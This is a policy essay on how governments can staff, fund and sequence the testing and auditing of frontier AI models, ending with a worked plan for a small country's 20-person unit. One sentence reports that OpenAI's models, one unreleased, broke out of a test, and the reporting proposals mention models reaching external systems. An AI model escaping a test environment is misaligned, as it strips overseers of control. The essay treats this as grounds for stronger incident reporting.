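| | Government testers | Private evaluators the state appoints | Private evaluators the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Security clearances and legal rights of access | Depends on security clearance | Depends on security clearance |
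| Independence | Answer to the public | Do good work to win reappointment | May be lenient to win reappointment |
| Staff | Slow to expand; expertise grows when the public is concerned | Specialists, but appointing them is slow | Specialists who are quick to hire |

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that involve national security or require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms supervised by a public body could audit a developer's management and security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the study shows who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure which arrangement prevents more accidents.

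Liability also affects private evaluators' independence. If people harmed by a model could sue its evaluator for careless work, the evaluator would have a reason, which the rating agencies lacked, to resist pressure from its client. California's law deals with the developer's liability. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This encourages developers to buy audits, but some may look for lenient ones.

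### Staff, fees and pay

Established safety regulators give some idea of the staff that public testing needs. Stein and colleagues estimate that American public bodies have about 1,800 people working on aviation audits, 1,200 on medical devices and 40 on nuclear cybersecurity. Technical specialists make up 70–90% of the staff in aviation and medical devices, and 40–60% in nuclear cybersecurity.

They adjusted these figures to the size of the American advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The aviation figure became 600–900 people, the medical figure 100–200, and the nuclear figure 1,250–2,000. They concluded that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people.

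The range is so wide because the method assumes that staff should grow in proportion to an industry's size. This assumption alone multiplies the 40 people in nuclear cybersecurity by more than 30. But an AI company can double its sales of the same model without giving testers any more models to examine. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry size may be a poor guide to the demand for audits.

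Their estimate for a single test is more useful. They assume some tests would need up to 12 auditors for each threat. Testing one model for three threats at once could then occupy 36 people, nearly the whole safety team of the EU's AI Office.

A large staff does not guarantee good supervision. Aviation had the largest auditing staff of the American regimes for which the study gives figures, yet Hadfield and Clark describe federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as grossly underfunded and inadequate. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported the problem. An assessor should therefore also check whether anyone acts on inspectors' warnings.

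Stein and colleagues recommend funding public testers and outside auditors with both public money and industry fees. New York and the EU's Digital Services Act already use such fees. Parliament should set the fee by formula, because a regulator that has to negotiate its income with three or four large companies could become as dependent on them as a private auditor is. California's panel proposed a surcharge on audit fees, but to fund a public computing service, not inspectors.

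Pay is harder to fix because civil-service scales usually cover a whole government. Stein and colleagues give a market salary of $122,000 for an American nuclear cybersecurity analyst and rate the scarcity of that skill as only medium. Britain's AISI pays a technical allowance for this reason. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI recruit quickly and pay competitively by using special hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the federal programme that subsidises semiconductor factories.

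OpenAI also wants experienced researchers to serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. They would bring recent knowledge of how the laboratories work, but some would expect to return to them. California's 12-month rule for auditors would be a sensible minimum for these researchers too. An institute needs enough permanent staff to continue its methods after the temporary researchers leave.

### Building capacity before using it

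Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before they know which rules they will need. Institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may act too late. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels between governments, legal definitions that officials can update, and the capacity to test models before release. They expect these steps to cost taxpayers money but to place almost no burden on companies.

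This fits the New Deal farm programme, which could rely on crop records that officials had already collected. But the claim about burdens is too optimistic, since Winter and Bullock include mandatory government testing among the options, and a mandatory test can delay a release. They also argue that almost any step that slightly improves the odds of a safe transition to very powerful AI is worth its drawbacks, but this does not help a small government decide what to build first.

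Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would first make CAISI permanent by statute and give it funding, staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine matters such as models in internal use and progress towards AI that improves itself.

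The order is sound because it avoids giving a few dozen people a legal duty they cannot perform. Other parts of the plan favour developers. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI can reasonably argue that this rule stops a slow agency from holding up every release, but it would also let Congress make the evaluations meaningless by cutting CAISI's budget. Moe would predict much the same of an agency whose opponents helped to design it.

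The plan would also override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework existed. Legislators should remember that OpenAI, which published the plan, would be subject to its rules. The plan's incident-reporting duty covers deployed models. About five weeks after OpenAI published the plan, the company's own models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test, so legislators should extend the reporting duty to testing.

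### An invented country with twenty officials

Imagine a country whose digital ministry has a 20-person technology unit. The unit runs a reliable system for hospitals, banks and power companies to report cyberattacks, but it cannot inspect anyone. No frontier developer has its headquarters in the country. Ministers want to require licences for frontier models.

The ministry should start by extending incident reporting to frontier developers that sell in the country. Developers should have to report near misses and any test in which a model reaches external systems. An expert report for California found that incident reporting "does not necessarily require AI-specific regulatory authority or tools", according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The ministry must still check its statute, because if the existing duty covers only essential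 services, parliament will have to add AI developers by name.

A calculation shows why reporting should come before licensing. Suppose the officials spend half their time on frontier AI and work 44 weeks a year. The unit then has

20 × ½ × 44 = 440 person-weeks a year.

If ten developers each report six incidents a year and each report takes two person-weeks, reporting uses 120 person-weeks, or 27% of that time. Now suppose the unit tests one model from each developer for three threats, with 12 people spending ten weeks on each threat. That would take

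10 × 3 × 12 × 10 = 3,600 person-weeks,

about eight times what the unit has. A licence from this unit would rest almost entirely on the developer's own tests.

The next step is a confidential register of models, which Hadfield proposes as the "seed crystal" for a later agency. Developers would disclose the computing power and data they used, the tests they ran and the risks they know of, but would not have to meet any standard. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered before buying it, which would give a small country some influence over foreign developers. Handling 30 entries a year at four person-weeks each would take another 120 person-weeks.

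Reporting is the better place to start, because the system for it already works and the first reports would show officials what to ask for in the register. The register would identify who has to report, but with about ten developers, officials can compile that list themselves.

After a year, ministers should review what has gone wrong. If officials keep learning of incidents from the press, the unit needs the power to demand records and fine companies that conceal incidents. If companies report incidents but nobody in the unit can assess the reports, it needs engineers first. Five or six would be a realistic start, perhaps hired on special pay or borrowed from a foreign testing institute.

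The country could later accept audits from firms that a larger jurisdiction has licensed. Hadfield and Clark point out that poorer countries can rely on richer countries' supervision in this way, but there will be too little supervision if every government does so. This option is not available yet, as California's criteria for approving such firms are due by May 2027.

Only then should parliament create a power to suspend a model's registration. It should give that power to an existing regulator that is used to issuing orders and defending them in court. It should also require a written opinion from the unit's engineers. California's proposals for emergency shutdowns are a useful template. An order would take effect at once, but a court could review it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift it when the immediate danger has passed.

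The main objection to this order is that the country would have little protection against a dangerous release for several years, because reports arrive after something has gone wrong. An early licensing law would not provide much protection either, because nobody in the unit could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In the meantime, ministers could arrange to receive warnings from foreign institutes and, when one arrives, ask developers to delay the release. A new agency would be worth its cost if the register and the reports produced more work than the unit and the existing regulator could handle.
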